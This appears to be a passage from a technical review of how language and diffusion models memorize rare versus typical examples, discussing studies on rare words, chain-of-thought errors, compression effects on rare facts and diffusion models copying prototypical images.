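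Abstaining prevents false answers, but people whom the training text rarely mentions would still get less useful answers about themselves. Letting the system look facts up can help them more. If it can find a document that gives a date, for example, the model doesn't need to have memorized that date. But search can fail, and the usual scoring then still rewards guessing over abstaining.

### Rare words

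The meaning of a new word is hard to guess from other words, while its plural usually follows a rule. If memorization matters, rarity should lower a model's accuracy on word meaning more than on grammar. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested both in 16 small models, half trained on 10 million words of English and half on 100 million.

In the test of meaning, a large model wrote sentences for pairs of equally frequent words. For "cat" and "boat", for example, the sentences were "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea". Swapping the two words makes both sentences wrong, and a small model passes if it assigns higher probability to the correct sentences. Other tests swapped forms of the same word, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", or broke the agreement between a noun and another word. Guessing would score 50%. The table shows how far accuracy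 fell from frequent to rare words in the models trained on 10 million words.

| Test | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Meaning | 31.9 |
| Word form | 19.9 |
| Agreement | 12.6 |

With 100 million words, accuracy on meaning still fell by 29.1 points. The training text usually contained enough information to do better, since Algayres and colleagues had kept only words whose use the large model could work out from a single training sentence with the word replaced by the invented word "blick". Giving the small models relevant text at test time improved scores for meaning in almost all of them, but not scores for grammar.

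The long-tail theory would predict this pattern, but any learner does worse with fewer examples, and the experiment did not measure memorization scores. Models trained on 100 million words understood rare words better than models trained on 10 million, even when the rare words had appeared equally often in both cases. The additional text presumably made the words' meanings easier to infer, which reduces the need to memorize.

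### Reasoning on unusual inputs

In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of memorization in OLMo 2, a model with 13 billion weights and public training data. They asked it to reason step by step through ordinary problems and unusual variants of them.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, unusual |
|---|---|---|
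| Word problems | 82.0% | 25.6% |
| Formulas | 89.8% | 39.3% |
| Counting items in a list | 43.1% | 19.2% |
| Capitalizing titles | 26.7% | 53.1% |

Rarity does not explain all of these differences. Some variants used longer numbers, longer lists or binary arithmetic, which also make a problem harder.

For each token in a reasoning step, Li and colleagues took the model's 20 most probable choices and correlated their probabilities with how often each choice followed the same preceding words in the training data. A high correlation suggests that the model is continuing a phrase common in its training data. In one counting problem, the model wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5" times, which is a common phrase but was the wrong count. This kind of local memorization was the main influence on up to 67% of wrong tokens.

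These scores measure reliance on very common text, whereas label memorization depends on a single rare example. The results are closer to the shortcuts in Waterbirds, where a usually reliable pattern fails on exceptions. They do not show whether memorizing more rare examples would help.

### Compressing language models

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) found little support for the prediction that compression hurts rare facts most, which would follow if it removed memorized content first. The paper tested compressed models on PopQA and Head-to-Tail, two sets of questions about popular and obscure subjects. On PopQA, popular facts usually lost a larger fraction of their original accuracy than rare ones. They would usually lose more percentage points too, since they generally started with higher accuracy. The difference was clearest under pruning, while standard quantization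 more often had small or mixed effects. The pattern was weaker on Head-to-Tail.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes what is apparently the same study, which it says covered three models with 8 or 9 billion weights and eleven compression methods. The paper's own results show a different kind of damage, in which heavily quantized small models still wrote rare words but could no longer define them. A test that checks only whether rare words appear in a model's output would miss this.

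The PopQA result counts against the simple prediction that compression erases rare facts first, but the theory allows for it. A model that never learned most rare facts has few to lose, just as the smallest groups in Feldman's setting lose little from a limit on memorization. For example, if a model answers 10% of questions about obscure people correctly, and half of those correct answers come from clues in the names, then only 5% of the questions are answered from memorized facts. A better test would measure memorization scores for individual facts before compression, then compare the losses at each score.

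Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, tested three quantization methods and found that they usually impaired factual recall slightly, more so in smaller models, and occasionally improved it. Low precision during training may have a different effect, because it can interfere with learning a fact in the first place. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that pretraining with 4-bit numbers slows the acquisition of rare facts. Slower learning does not necessarily cause a permanent loss, but the model has few chances to catch up on a fact that appears only once.

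In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed memorized content more directly. They split a model's weights into components according to how sharply the loss curves along each one, then removed the low-curvature components, which seem to serve narrow purposes. This consistently impaired arithmetic and the recall of facts from memory, but the model could still reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text. The results suggest that factual recall depends on specialized parts of the network, but the researchers did not compare rare facts with common ones.

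Less common languages may follow another pattern. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) counts low-resource languages as part of the long tail, together with rare names and specialist knowledge. In Feldman's terms, however, a language is a large subgroup. Its grammar and common words recur in many sentences, so a model can learn them without memorizing any single sentence. Compression could still hurt such a language by damaging these general features, but results for rare facts in English don't indicate how much.

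### Image generators copy typical examples first

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. With enough training, it begins to reproduce its training images. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found that it copies prototypical examples before rare ones.

Their main experiments used strings of 16 symbols. Fixed rules, some common and others rare, built each string from parts made of smaller parts, much as a face consists of eyes and a mouth. The model trained on 20,000 different strings out of the roughly 6.4 billion that the rules allowed. At intervals during training, the researchers generated 100,000 strings and recorded when each training string first appeared. Strings made of common parts appeared earlier on average. Luck can hardly explain the copies,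 because if all valid strings were equally likely, a model that had memorized nothing would have about a 1 in 64,000 chance of producing a given training string among 100,000.

The same happened with 10,000 CelebA portraits. Faces with common combinations of attributes appeared earlier than those with rare ones. By the end of training, 29% of the generated images were copies.

Feldman and Zhang found high memorization scores mainly for atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled images. Their finding need not conflict with this result, because their scores concern labels. A network can label an ordinary portrait correctly without having seen it, but a model is unlikely to reproduce that portrait exactly unless it trained on it. Copying therefore requires memorization even for typical images, and it is easier when their parts are common because the model has already learned those parts from other images.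 Usynin and colleagues note that Feldman's definition extends to generative models with a suitable measure of performance. If that measure is exact reproduction instead of a correct label, typical examples can have higher scores than atypical ones.

The diffusion experiments also measured when copying began, not whether it improved results on new examples, so they don't test Feldman's claim about accuracy. They did show, however, that around the start of copying, the models produced too many common features and too few rare ones. This phase lasted longer in smaller models, and stopping training when the loss on new data began to rise generally avoided this imbalance. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues leave open whether language models also copy typical examples first. Several earlier studies had found that rare or atypical texts were overrepresented among the passages language models memorize.
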